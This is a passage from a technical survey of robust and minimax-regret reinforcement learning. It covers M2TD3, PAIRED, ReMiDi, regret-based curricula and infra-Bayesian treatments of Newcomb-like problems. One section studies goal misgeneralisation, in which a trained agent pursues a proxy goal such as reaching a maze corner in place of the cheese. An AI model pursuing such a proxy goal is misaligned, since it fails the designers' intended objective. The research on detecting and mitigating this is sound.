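"Fast" assumes that the minimum at a single state is easy to compute, as it is for an interval.

Robust problems with rectangular transitions can still be hard to solve if the costs are uncertain too. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) considers a finite set of possible cost functions that does not split by state, and shows that finding a policy within ε of the best is NP-hard for any ε below γ²/(2(2 − γ)), which is about 0.37 at γ = 0.9. The worst transitions depend on which cost function the adversary chooses, so the worst-case transitions at different states are linked again despite rectangularity.

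*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness proof for evaluating a policy does not apply to sets that limit the overall size of the deviation from a reference model. In such a set, the adversary divides one limited amount of error among all states. This does not guarantee a fast algorithm, but these sets are natural, and the paper argues that researchers dismissed them too early.

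The same paper cites a bound of order ε⁻⁴ on the number of iterations that robust policy gradient methods need to come within ε of the best policy. These methods improve a policy step by step against its current worst environment. In the construction behind the 2026 hardness result, the worst environment comes from a short list and is easy to find, so a modest number of iterations would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Unless P equals NP, the bound therefore either does not apply to that construction or omits very large factors.

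### Training a policy and its worst environment together

Value iteration stores one number per state, which is impossible for a walking robot with continuous joint angles. Neural networks can replace the table of values, and small gradient steps can replace the exact maximum and minimum. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) introduced M2TD3, a method of this kind that extends TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control.

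M2TD3 needs a simulator with adjustable parameters, such as the mass of a pole or the friction of a surface. Their real value ω is unknown but stays fixed during an episode. Tanabe and colleagues give as examples mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from one another, and a single arm that ages too slowly to change within one episode.

The method trains a policy, a critic and a small set of candidate worst parameters. The critic is a network that estimates the future reward from a state and action when the parameter is ω. Training repeats four steps:

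1. Draw a parameter, at first uniformly and later close to the current candidates, and run the policy in the simulator with some added noise.
2. Store what happened, together with the parameter.
3. Adjust the critic to fit a random sample of the stored steps.
4. Find the candidate under which the critic predicts the lowest reward. Move the policy a little towards a higher prediction there, and at the same time move that candidate a little towards a lower one.

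Including ω in the critic lets experience with one parameter inform predictions about others. The policy itself does not see ω.

Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on 19 tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with one to three unknown parameters each. They trained ten policies per task and method, then ran each policy 30 times at every point of a grid of 10, 100 or 1,000 parameter values. They took the lowest average on the grid as the worst case, so a policy might do worse between grid points. They mainly compared M2TD3 with domain randomisation, which draws the parameters uniformly for every episode and maximises average reward.

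| Task | M2TD3, worst case | Randomisation, worst case | M2TD3, average | Randomisation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |

M2TD3 had better worst-case performance in 13 of the 19 tasks, and randomisation had better average performance in 13, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. On the pendulum, randomisation did well for most pole masses but badly for the smallest, a weakness that a worst-case method should correct.

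The last row, Small HalfCheetah 1, has a narrower range of parameters than HalfCheetah 1. Randomisation beat M2TD3 there even on the worst case, which randomisation is not designed to maximise, so M2TD3 did not find the max-min policy. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when performance varies little over the range, raising the average also raises the minimum, and that the average is easier to optimise reliably.

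### How the training fails

An older method, Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), takes turns. It optimises the policy against the current environment, then the environment against the new policy. Such turns can go on forever, like the cycle from S to B to T to A and back to S. They can also diverge when there is a perfectly good solution to find. Tanabe and colleagues illustrate this with the function

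y² − x² + αxy

where the policy picks x to maximise it and the adversary picks y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. The best reply to y is x = αy/2, and the best reply to x is y = −αx/2. With α = 3, starting from x = 1, the replies are y = −1.5, x = −2.25, y = 3.375 and x ≈ 5.1, further from the solution each time.

Small simultaneous steps avoid the problem here. If both players move by 0.1 times their slope, their distance from the solution shrinks by about 15% per step. But if the square terms are removed, leaving only 3xy, the same steps move the players about 4% further away each time. The game between mixtures of S and T and priors on A and B has no square terms either, so simultaneous steps are only a partial fix. In the experiments, when both methods were built on an older algorithm called DDPG, the simultaneous version had a higher worst case than RARL in all 19 tasks.

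The search for the worst parameter can also get stuck in a local minimum of the critic's prediction, and the policy then becomes robust only to parameters near that minimum. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates and redraws any that comes too close to another or is seldom the worst. On the pendulum task, the worst-case reward fell from 822 to 577 with a single candidate, and from 822 to 541 when candidates that were seldom the worst were kept. Redrawing candidates that were too close together made no clear difference.

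If the search misses the worst environment, the computed guarantee is too high, and the user gets no warning during training. This is more dangerous than the mistake that rectangularity causes, which makes the guarantee too low by giving the adversary too much freedom. rfPG avoids the more dangerous mistake by searching its finite set of models exactly, which is not generally possible with a continuous range of parameters.

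Giving the adversary too much freedom hurts training as well. M3DDPG, another method in the comparison, learns values as if the worst parameter could change at every step. The parameter was fixed in these tasks, and the DDPG version of M2TD3 beat M3DDPG on the worst case in 17 of 19. On HalfCheetah 1, it scored 2,240 and M3DDPG scored −130. This gap parallels the effect of the alternating λ, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

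Finally, the policy may be unable to learn anything from the worst environment. An environment with no reward, which can make the least favourable prior useless as a guide, also stalls training. If the running example had such an environment C, the lowest value would be 0 for every policy, so training would have no gradient to follow. The same happens if C does offer a reward but an untrained policy never finds it. Skills learned in A and B might eventually make C solvable, but an adversary that always picks C prevents the policy from learning them. Domain randomisation avoids this problem because it keeps visiting A and B, and an adversary that maximises regret would have no reason to pick an environment where every policy does equally badly.

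### Robustness from data on one environment

M2TD3 can run its simulator at any parameter value, but many users have only data recorded in a single environment. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) addresses this case for behaviour foundation models, which train on exploratory data without a particular task and can then imitate an expert from a few demonstrations. The pretrained model contains a family of policies, each selected by a short vector z. Normally the user picks the z whose policy differs least from the expert's actions, averaged over the states in the demonstrations.

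Agrawal and colleagues keep the same pretraining but instead pick the z whose average difference is lowest under the worst transition probabilities in a set. The set is rectangular. After each state and action, the distribution over next states may differ from the one in the data by up to ε′ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

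The data contain no examples of the changed environments, so the method converts a change in dynamics into a change in how often the expert visits each state. If every transition distribution moves by at most ε′, the discounted visit frequencies move by at most γε′/(1 − γ). The adversary can then reweight the recorded states. Suppose the imitation error is 0.1 in states that make up 90% of the data and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.19. An adversary who may shift 20% of the weight moves it to the states with the higher error, which raises the average to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37. Choosing z to lower this figure puts more emphasis on the states where the policy imitates the expert badly.

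The conversion is loose when the future counts heavily. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 in each transition distribution allows the frequencies to shift by 0.99, out of a possible 1. A second, slower version of the method therefore allows only frequencies that an expert could produce in some actual environment, which excludes many impossible reweightings.

In tests on three simulated bodies, both versions performed much better than the ordinary method when the dynamics changed, and remained competitive when they did not. They were orders of magnitude faster than earlier robust imitation methods, which train separately for each task. Neither version guarantees good reward, because the objective measures how closely the policy copies the expert in states the expert would reach, and an action that suited the original environment may be poor after the dynamics change.

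## Minimising the largest regret

An environment where every policy does equally badly can stall max-min training, and milder versions of this problem are common. In the running example, a policy can get at most 10 in A and only 4 in B, so the max-min policy scores 1.6 more in B than always playing S, but 6.4 less in A.

Savage proposed regret, the shortfall from the best attainable value, in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). If all policies do equally badly in an environment, they all have zero regret there, so that environment does not affect the choice of policy.

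### Regret as a threshold

A minimax-regret policy makes its largest regret over the class as small as possible. Keeping regret to at most r everywhere means that

V(π, e) ≥ max_π′ V(π′, e) − r for every e in E

This is a threshold requirement in which g(e) is the best attainable value minus r. The minimax-regret policy meets it for the smallest possible r.

If the agent plays S with probability p and T otherwise, its regret is 10 − (2 + 8p) = 8 − 8p in A and 4 − (4 − 2p) = 2p in B. Both regrets equal 1.6 at p = 0.8. A higher p would raise the regret in B, and a lower p would raise it in A.

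| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| T | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| U | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Max-min, p = 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Minimax regret, p = 0.8 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Minimising the largest regret also reverses the choice between running the machine fast and running it slowly. The largest regret of running slowly is 20 − 17 = 3, when the machine never breaks. The largest regret of running fast is only about 0.3, at the highest breakdown probability.

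As in the max-min game, a prior can show that no policy does better. If A has probability 0.2, S and T both have an average regret of 1.6 and U has 2.2, so no mixture can keep its regret below 1.6 in both environments. The least favourable prior for values also gives A probability 0.2, because in both games the adversary has to make S and T equally good. The same prior therefore supports both p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, so the agent cannot use it to choose between them.

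Kosoy has remarked that minimax regret reduces to ordinary max-min if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In the example, adding a bonus of 6 to every value in B makes the best attainable value 10 in both environments. The max-min policy then satisfies 2 + 8p = 10 − 2p, which gives p = 0.8. Methods such as the linear program therefore also work for regret once the best value in each environment is known. However, the bonus depends on the rewards. If T earned 5 in B instead of 4, the bonus would have to be 5, even if B otherwise worked exactly as before. A hypothesis that includes the bonus therefore depends on the utility function as well as on how the world works.

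### Policies that the agent never uses

Regret depends on which policies are available, so adding a policy can change the agent's choice even if the agent never uses it. Suppose a new policy W earns −30 in A and 10 in B. The best attainable value in B rises from 4 to 10, and a mixture of S and T now has regret 8 − 8p in A and 6 + 2p in B. Both equal 6.4 at p = 0.2. Giving W any weight would increase the largest regret, because W has a regret of 40 in A. Adding W therefore cuts the probability of S from 0.8 to 0.2, although the agent never plays W. The max-min policy stays the same.

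Gustafsson's impossibility proof assumes that adding or removing other options never changes how two options compare, and minimax regret violates this assumption. One defence of the rule is that W shows how much an agent could gain in B, which is relevant to how much it loses by playing something else. This defence is weaker when the set of policies is arbitrary. If a designer enlarges a neural network enough to represent W, the recommended mixture of S and T changes, although both policies work as before.

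Savage himself moved away from minimax rules. In a later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), he listed them among the ill-founded devices of the frequentist schools. He thought carefully studying which decision rules are undominated leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

### Clear successes and failures

Minimax regret has an advantage over max-min and averaging when every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, because it then selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* for tasks where the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread within either group. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has regret smaller than the gap in every environment.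 Any policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret at least as large as the gap there, so it cannot minimise the largest regret.

Max-min lacks this property. Suppose there are two environments, and one policy earns 0 in both while another earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Max-min chooses the first policy, which never succeeds, because its lowest value is higher by 1.

Averaging can also favour a policy that sometimes fails. Dennis and colleagues describe five environments in which a safe policy always earns 75, which counts as a success. Each of five risky policies fails in a different environment, earning 0 there and 100 in the other four. With equal weights, each risky policy averages 80, so averaging prefers it to the safe one. Minimising the largest regret selects the safe policy, whose largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each risky policy.

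The example works only if the agent does not randomise. An even lottery over the five risky policies has an expected value of 80 in every environment, so its largest regret is 20. An agent using minimax regret would choose this lottery over the safe policy, although the lottery fails one time in five. The theorem does not cover such lotteries, because a mixture's expected value can lie between the values of failure and success.

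### Estimating regret with a second agent

A rule for comparing policies can also determine which environments a policy trains on. Domain randomisation corresponds to averaging with equal weights, and an adversary that minimises reward corresponds to max-min. Dennis and colleagues prove that almost any ranking of finitely many deterministic policies is equivalent to ranking them by an average over environments, provided that the prior may depend on the policy. Max-min, for example, puts all the weight on environment B when scoring policy S, and all the weight on A when scoring T. The main condition is that if one policy's worst value exceeds another's best, the second must not rank above the first. Nearly every rule meets this condition, so the result gives no reason to prefer any particular rule.

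In *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, Dennis (2023) interprets worst-case rules as claims about the agent's own policy. Minimising the largest regret, for instance, is like telling the agent that its policy will probably do much worse than was possible.

Training on high-regret environments requires an estimate of regret, and exact regret requires the best attainable value in each environment. Finding that value can be as hard as the original problem. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced, uses the performance of a second agent instead. The user supplies a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Three neural networks then learn together: the protagonist, which is the policy the user wants, an antagonist that attempts the same tasks, and an adversary that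 designs the environments. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary designs an environment. In a maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the environment several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the protagonist to lower this estimate, and the antagonist and adversary to raise it.

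If a maze has no path to the goal, both agents score zero and the adversary gets no reward. The adversary is rewarded when the antagonist solves a maze that the protagonist cannot. If faster solutions earn more, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest of these mazes, because the antagonist solves them quickly. Once the protagonist has learned to solve them, the adversary has to design harder ones, which creates a curriculum without anyone having to write it by hand.

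### What the equilibrium guarantees

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy at such an equilibrium is minimax-regret if the antagonist and the adversary also cannot gain by changing their strategies together. The two then act as a single opponent that finds the protagonist's largest true regret, and the minimax theorem applies.

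Without this extra condition, the result can be much worse. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist both always play T, and the adversary always chooses B. The estimated regret is 4 − 4 = 0. Neither agent can do better in B, and the adversary gains nothing by choosing A, where both agents earn 2, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the protagonist's true regret in A is 8. The estimate would reveal this only if the antagonist switched to S and the adversary switched to A at the same time. For equilibria without such coordination, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. This guarantee is weak if the antagonist performs poorly, and training may not reach an equilibrium.

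PAIRED can underestimate regret because the antagonist may not be optimal. If neither agent can solve a difficult but solvable maze, the estimate is zero and the adversary has no reason to use the maze again.

PAIRED can also overestimate regret when luck matters, because it uses the antagonist's best attempt. Suppose the task is to guess a fair coin flip for a reward of 1, and each agent makes four attempts. The antagonist guesses correctly at least once with probability 15/16, while the protagonist averages 0.5. The estimated regret therefore averages about 0.44, although no policy can do better than the protagonist.

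Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on mazes the agents had not seen in training, with five training runs per method and ten trials per run. In the two hardest mazes, PAIRED's protagonist reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained with a reward-minimising adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomisation never succeeded. They also trained a simulated hopping robot while an adversary applied forces to its joints. Once the adversary could use its full strength, the reward-minimising version kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

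Dennis's thesis reports two other ways of estimating regret, neither of which relies on coordination between antagonist and adversary. Agents trained with them still solved mazes better than those trained with domain randomisation or the adversary that minimised reward, but not as well as PAIRED's.

### Why learning can stagnate

Minimax regret ranks policies only by their largest regret. Suppose the running example also includes an environment D, which the agent recognises immediately and where it can earn either 0 or 1, so its regret there is at most 1. A policy that plays S with probability 0.8 in A and B, and always earns 0 in D, has a largest regret of 1.6. Minimax regret therefore ranks it equal to a policy that does the same in A and B but earns 1 in D.

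Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show how this can stop learning altogether. Their class contains ordinary mazes and T-shaped mazes in which the goal is to the left or the right, but the agent cannot tell which. In a T-maze the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. Turning left or right at random gets 0 on average, while always turning the correct way for that maze gets 1, so the regret is 1, and no policy can have lower regret in both T-mazes. In ordinary mazes the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret is at most 0.9. A regret-maximising adversary therefore eventually presents only T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes.

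Their remedy, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, solves a sequence of smaller problems:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the environments that the adversary chooses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour after every history that can occur in those environments.
3. Minimise the largest regret over the remaining environments by changing only what the policy does after other histories.
4. Fix the new behaviour in the same way, and continue until no environments remain.

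In the example with D, this fixes p = 0.8 for an agent that could be in either A or B, and then trains it to earn 1 in D. Beukman and colleagues prove that a new round never changes the regret in environments from earlier rounds. It also never increases the largest regret among the remaining environments, because the agent could always keep its old policy. But it may not reduce that regret as far as possible, because if a remaining environment looks like a T-maze at first, the agent has to follow the fixed behaviour until it sees a difference.

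Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this procedure with a small number of training rounds. They compared it with robust prioritised level replay (PLR⊥), which generates random environments, keeps those with the highest regret in a buffer and trains only on the buffer. In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary could hide or reveal the answer. The reward was 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other, multiplied by ten when the answer was hidden. A random guess therefore had an expected regret of about 19.7 when the answer was hidden, while regret was at most 2 when it was visible. PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its agent failed even when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent was always right when the answer was visible, and both agents guessed about equally well when it was hidden.

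In another test, four simulated robots had to learn to walk, but the adversary could instead set a guessing task with a large reward or penalty. After training, the ant-like robot scored 257 at walking with ReMiDi, compared with −50 with PLR⊥.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain unavoidable regret and gave the algorithms exact regret values. They note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, where one policy could often do well in every environment. Inexact regret estimates also made stagnation less severe, so it may matter more as the estimates improve. ReMiDi must know which histories can occur in which environments, which may be impractical outside simple simulations.

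### Minimax regret and goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner earns almost as much reward in training as going to the cheese. A mouse that learned to go to the corner will still go there when the cheese is somewhere else.

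"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal. A maze, or level, is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a value under the true goal more than C below the best possible. In all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after training, and let all values lie between 0 and 1.

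Ordinary training maximises average value only approximately, so suppose it may return any policy whose average value is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, such a policy can pursue the proxy goal in every level. It loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α. After training, its average loss is more than βC. For example, if α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.5 afterwards.

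Minimax-regret training gives a stronger guarantee. Because the agent can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal in every level, so the minimum largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore average regret of at most ε under any distribution of levels. Conversely, any policy that meets this average bound under every distribution is within ε of the minimum. If the adversary finds the largest regret only approximately, the bound increases by the size of its error.

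These theorems establish which policies approximate training allows, not which ones it will find. They also compare requirements of unequal difficulty, since losing at most ε in every level is much harder than losing at most ε on average. They show the advantage of coming close to minimax regret, but only experiments can show whether training does.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see which level it is in. In the running example, the minimax-regret policy earns 8.4 in A, which is 1.6 less than S. If the agent meets only A after training, it keeps losing that 1.6 because it was hedging against B. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the extra loss is at most the difference between the minimax regret and the lowest average regret attainable under the new distribution. Here that difference is 1.6 − 0, which equals the loss.

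### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of random maze on a 13-by-13 grid.

| Task | Source of reward | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reaching the cheese | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | reaching the cheese | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish in separate random places |
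| Keys and Chests | opening chests, which uses up keys | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

The proxy goals are reaching the corner, reaching the dish and collecting keys. The classification is approximate, because walls sometimes block the cheese and random placement sometimes puts it in the corner or on the dish. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input encodes the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, to encourage the agent to follow the dish.

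The study compared domain randomisation with PLR⊥ and ACCEL. ACCEL also makes small random changes to levels in its buffer and keeps the changed levels with the highest estimated regret. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and for comparison the study also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. It then tested all the agents on distinguishing levels.

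The regret-based methods used two values for the best attainable return. One was the highest return achieved on the level so far in training. The other was the true maximum, which a separate program calculated for each maze. That calculation is possible in these small mazes but not in most real tasks.

Domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent it. The agents that misgeneralised still did well in ordinary levels and often achieved the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so they had not simply failed to learn. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods avoided misgeneralisation at 1%, and some did so with even fewer distinguishing levels. With the true maximum, ACCEL did well in all three tasks even when only 1 training level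 in 100,000 was distinguishing.

The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run for the same number of training steps, because they also had to evaluate levels. The extra running time does not explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, when distinguishing levels were very rare, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation did less to prevent misgeneralisation than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

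In several cases the regret-based methods did not find a minimax-regret policy. PLR⊥ can repeat a distinguishing level only after drawing it at random, so it failed when these levels were too rare. ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even when the original training set had no distinguishing levels, but only if its changes to levels could create them. Some agents that did well overall failed when the cheese was in particular places.

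The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it used past attempts to estimate the best possible return. Agents rarely achieve a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the adversary missed many distinguishing levels. ACCEL did not have this problem when it used the true maximum return, so the estimate caused the failure.

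Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried adversaries that minimised reward instead of maximising regret. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffers were unsolvable, compared with 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

These results apply only when the simulator can produce distinguishing levels and the reward is correct in them. If the reward is wrong in rare situations, an adversary that seeks out those situations could train the agent towards the wrong goal.

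### Alternatives to exact regret

Later work still seeks better estimates of regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps minimax regret as the aim because, under suitable conditions on the rewards, the agent at equilibrium can solve every solvable level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead chooses levels by learnability, which is high when the agent solves a level sometimes but not reliably. This avoids the need to find the optimal policy for each level.

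Learnability does not offer the same guarantee as minimax regret. A solvable level that the agent never solves has high regret but no learnability, so training may neglect it. Learnability can also be misleading in T-mazes, where an agent that guesses will reach the goal half the time. These mazes therefore appear highly learnable however long the agent trains.

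## Excluding environments by changing the value function

An environment where every policy does equally badly has no effect on minimax regret, but it can make max-min useless. Suppose the agent might face A, B or a third environment, C, where every policy earns 1. S, T, U and all their mixtures earn at least 2 in both A and B, so C is the worst case for all of them. The max-min rule therefore ranks the mixture that guarantees 3.6 in A and B equal to T, which guarantees only 2.

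One remedy is to keep C in the class and raise its value. If every policy gets c in C, a policy whose lowest value in A and B is m has a lowest value of min(m, c) over all three environments.

| Value of C | Best guarantee over A, B and C | Mixtures of S and T that attain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | all |
| 3 | 3 | p from 0.125 to 0.5 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | p from 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 3.6 or more | 3.6 | p = 0.2 only |

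If the value in C is 3.6 or more, C doesn't change any policy's lowest value, because no policy guarantees more than 3.6 across A and B.

The same reasoning works in any class. The minimum never falls on an environment whose value is above the rest, so the designer can exclude an environment from the comparison by giving it a value at least as high as the best guarantee that the other environments allow. An infinite value is always high enough. This can seem backwards, because the designer makes a cautious agent ignore an environment by assigning it a high value.

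### Raising a value and deleting an environment

Deleting C from the class leads to the same choice as raising its value. Either way, the agent still earns 1 if C turns out to be the real environment, and its guarantee of 3.6 covers only A and B. Ignoring C does no harm here because the agent would earn 1 there whatever it did. But if S earned −50 in C and T earned 1, excluding C would hide a danger, and the designer would need good grounds for thinking that C cannot occur.

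Under some rules, C doesn't affect which policy is chosen even if the value function is unchanged. Minimax regret is one such rule, because every policy has zero regret in C. Averaging is another. If C has weight 0.5 and A and B have 0.25 each, S averages 3.5, while T and U average 2. Each of these averages is half the policy's equal-weight average over A and B, plus 0.5 from C, so including C cannot change the order of the policies.

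Both rules ignore C only because all policies do equally well there. Sometimes a designer needs to exclude an environment for some policies and keep it for others. Because V(π, e) depends on both the policy and the environment, the designer can do this by making it infinite for particular pairs, whereas deleting the environment would remove it for every policy. Each policy's lowest value then comes from the environments that are not excluded for that policy.

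### The Nirvana trick

An environment that predicts the agent's behaviour calls for this kind of exclusion. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. An agent faces a transparent box that contains 1 and an opaque box that contains either 100 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is never wrong has already put 100 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

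Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, recommends taking both boxes because the contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory, which treats the action as evidence about the world, recommends taking one box because agents who do so find 100 in it.

The problem does not fit the usual definition of an environment, because the contents of the box depend on the agent's policy and not just on its actions so far. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism together, made it fit with a method they call the Nirvana trick:

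1. Write down the problem with the prediction as a variable.
2. Set the prediction to each deterministic policy in turn. Each setting gives an ordinary environment with a hard-coded prediction, and these environments form the class.
3. If the agent ever acts against the hard-coded prediction, end the history and give the agent infinite reward. This imaginary outcome is Nirvana.
4. Choose the policy with the highest minimum.

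| Policy | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both boxes | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, without the trick | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, without the trick | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| One box, with the trick | 100 | ∞ | 100 |
| Both boxes, with the trick | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

A plain max-min agent takes both boxes, because if it took only the opaque box, it might find it empty. The trick assigns that outcome infinite value, so it is never the minimum. Taking only the opaque box then guarantees 100, while taking both guarantees 1.

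Infra-Bayesian writers describe the trick as making Murphy, an imagined adversary, afraid to mispredict the agent. Murphy is only a name for the minimum in the formula. Each policy's lowest value now comes from the environment that predicts it correctly, and the agent never receives the infinite reward.

The trick works only if every policy has at least one environment where it has no chance of reaching Nirvana. Suppose the class left out the environment where the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes. The worst-case value of taking both boxes would then be infinite, so the agent would take both, expecting a reward it would never receive. The real predictor would foresee this, and the agent would get 1.

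Randomised policies violate this condition even when the class is complete. An agent that decides by flipping a fair coin has a 50% chance of contradicting the prediction in each environment, so its expected value is infinite in both. This is another reason infra-Bayesianism uses deterministic policies.

### Why a finite reward may be too small

Infinite rewards complicate the mathematics, but a large finite reward can fail when false predictions are rarely revealed. In Newcomb's problem, any reward of 100 or more would be enough, because an agent that differs from the prediction always reveals the difference.

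Let x be a policy's value when the prediction is correct, and y its value when the prediction is false but the agent's actions never contradict it. Suppose that they do contradict it with probability ε, and that Nirvana is worth N. The policy's value under the false prediction is then

(1 − ε)y + εN

This must be at least x to keep the false prediction from lowering the minimum, which means that

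N − y ≥ (x − y)/ε

The left side, the bonus for exposing the prediction, must be at least the loss caused by the false prediction divided by the probability of exposing it. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no finite bonus works in every problem. An infinite bonus works whenever ε is above zero.

A variant in which both boxes are transparent shows how large the bonus may have to be. The predictor puts 100 in the large box if it expects that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. Otherwise it leaves the large box empty with probability 1 − ε and fills it by mistake with probability ε.

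A good policy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. This policy earns 100 if the prediction is correct. But if the predictor wrongly predicts that the agent will always take both boxes, the agent usually finds the large box empty, takes both and earns 1. The agent contradicts the prediction only when the large box is full by mistake. The loss is 99, so the bonus must be at least 9,900 when ε = 0.01, and 99,000 when ε = 0.001.

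If Nirvana is worth only 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the policy's guarantee is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. An agent offered a sure 50 instead of playing would accept it, although playing would earn 100.

Discounting weakens a finite bonus further. If the contradiction comes k steps later, the bonus is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 steps, the bonus must be about 194 times as large to have the same effect as an undelayed one. An infinite bonus stays infinite after discounting.

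Kosoy and Appel also consider a Nirvana that gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step forever. This version is more elegant mathematically and fits better with learning theory, but it covers fewer problems. If total reward is rescaled so that receiving 1 forever is worth 1, a contradiction after k steps with probability ε adds at most εγᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.01, it cannot outweigh a loss greater than 0.01. The predictions must therefore concern situations that are reasonably likely and not too far in the future.

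Repetition makes this smaller reward more effective. If an agent plays the transparent game with ε = 0.01 many times, and the predictor makes the same false prediction every time, the probability that the error stays hidden is 37% after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000. The delay also matters less as the agent becomes more patient, because γᵏ approaches 1.

### Contradictions as lost probability

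*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* sets out a newer version of the theory that needs no special reward. It uses losses between 0 and 1, and the agent minimises its highest expected loss. If the agent acts against the hard-coded prediction, the model treats this as a logical contradiction and the history stops. The calculation leaves out that history's probability, so the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1. The omitted history adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction counts the same as the best possible outcome.

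One worked example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains the agent nothing, and agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse. But an agent that commits to a policy before the flip expects $4,950 from paying and nothing from refusing.

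Winning $10,000 has a loss of 0, losing $100 has a loss of 1, and breaking even has a loss of about 0.99.

| Policy | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

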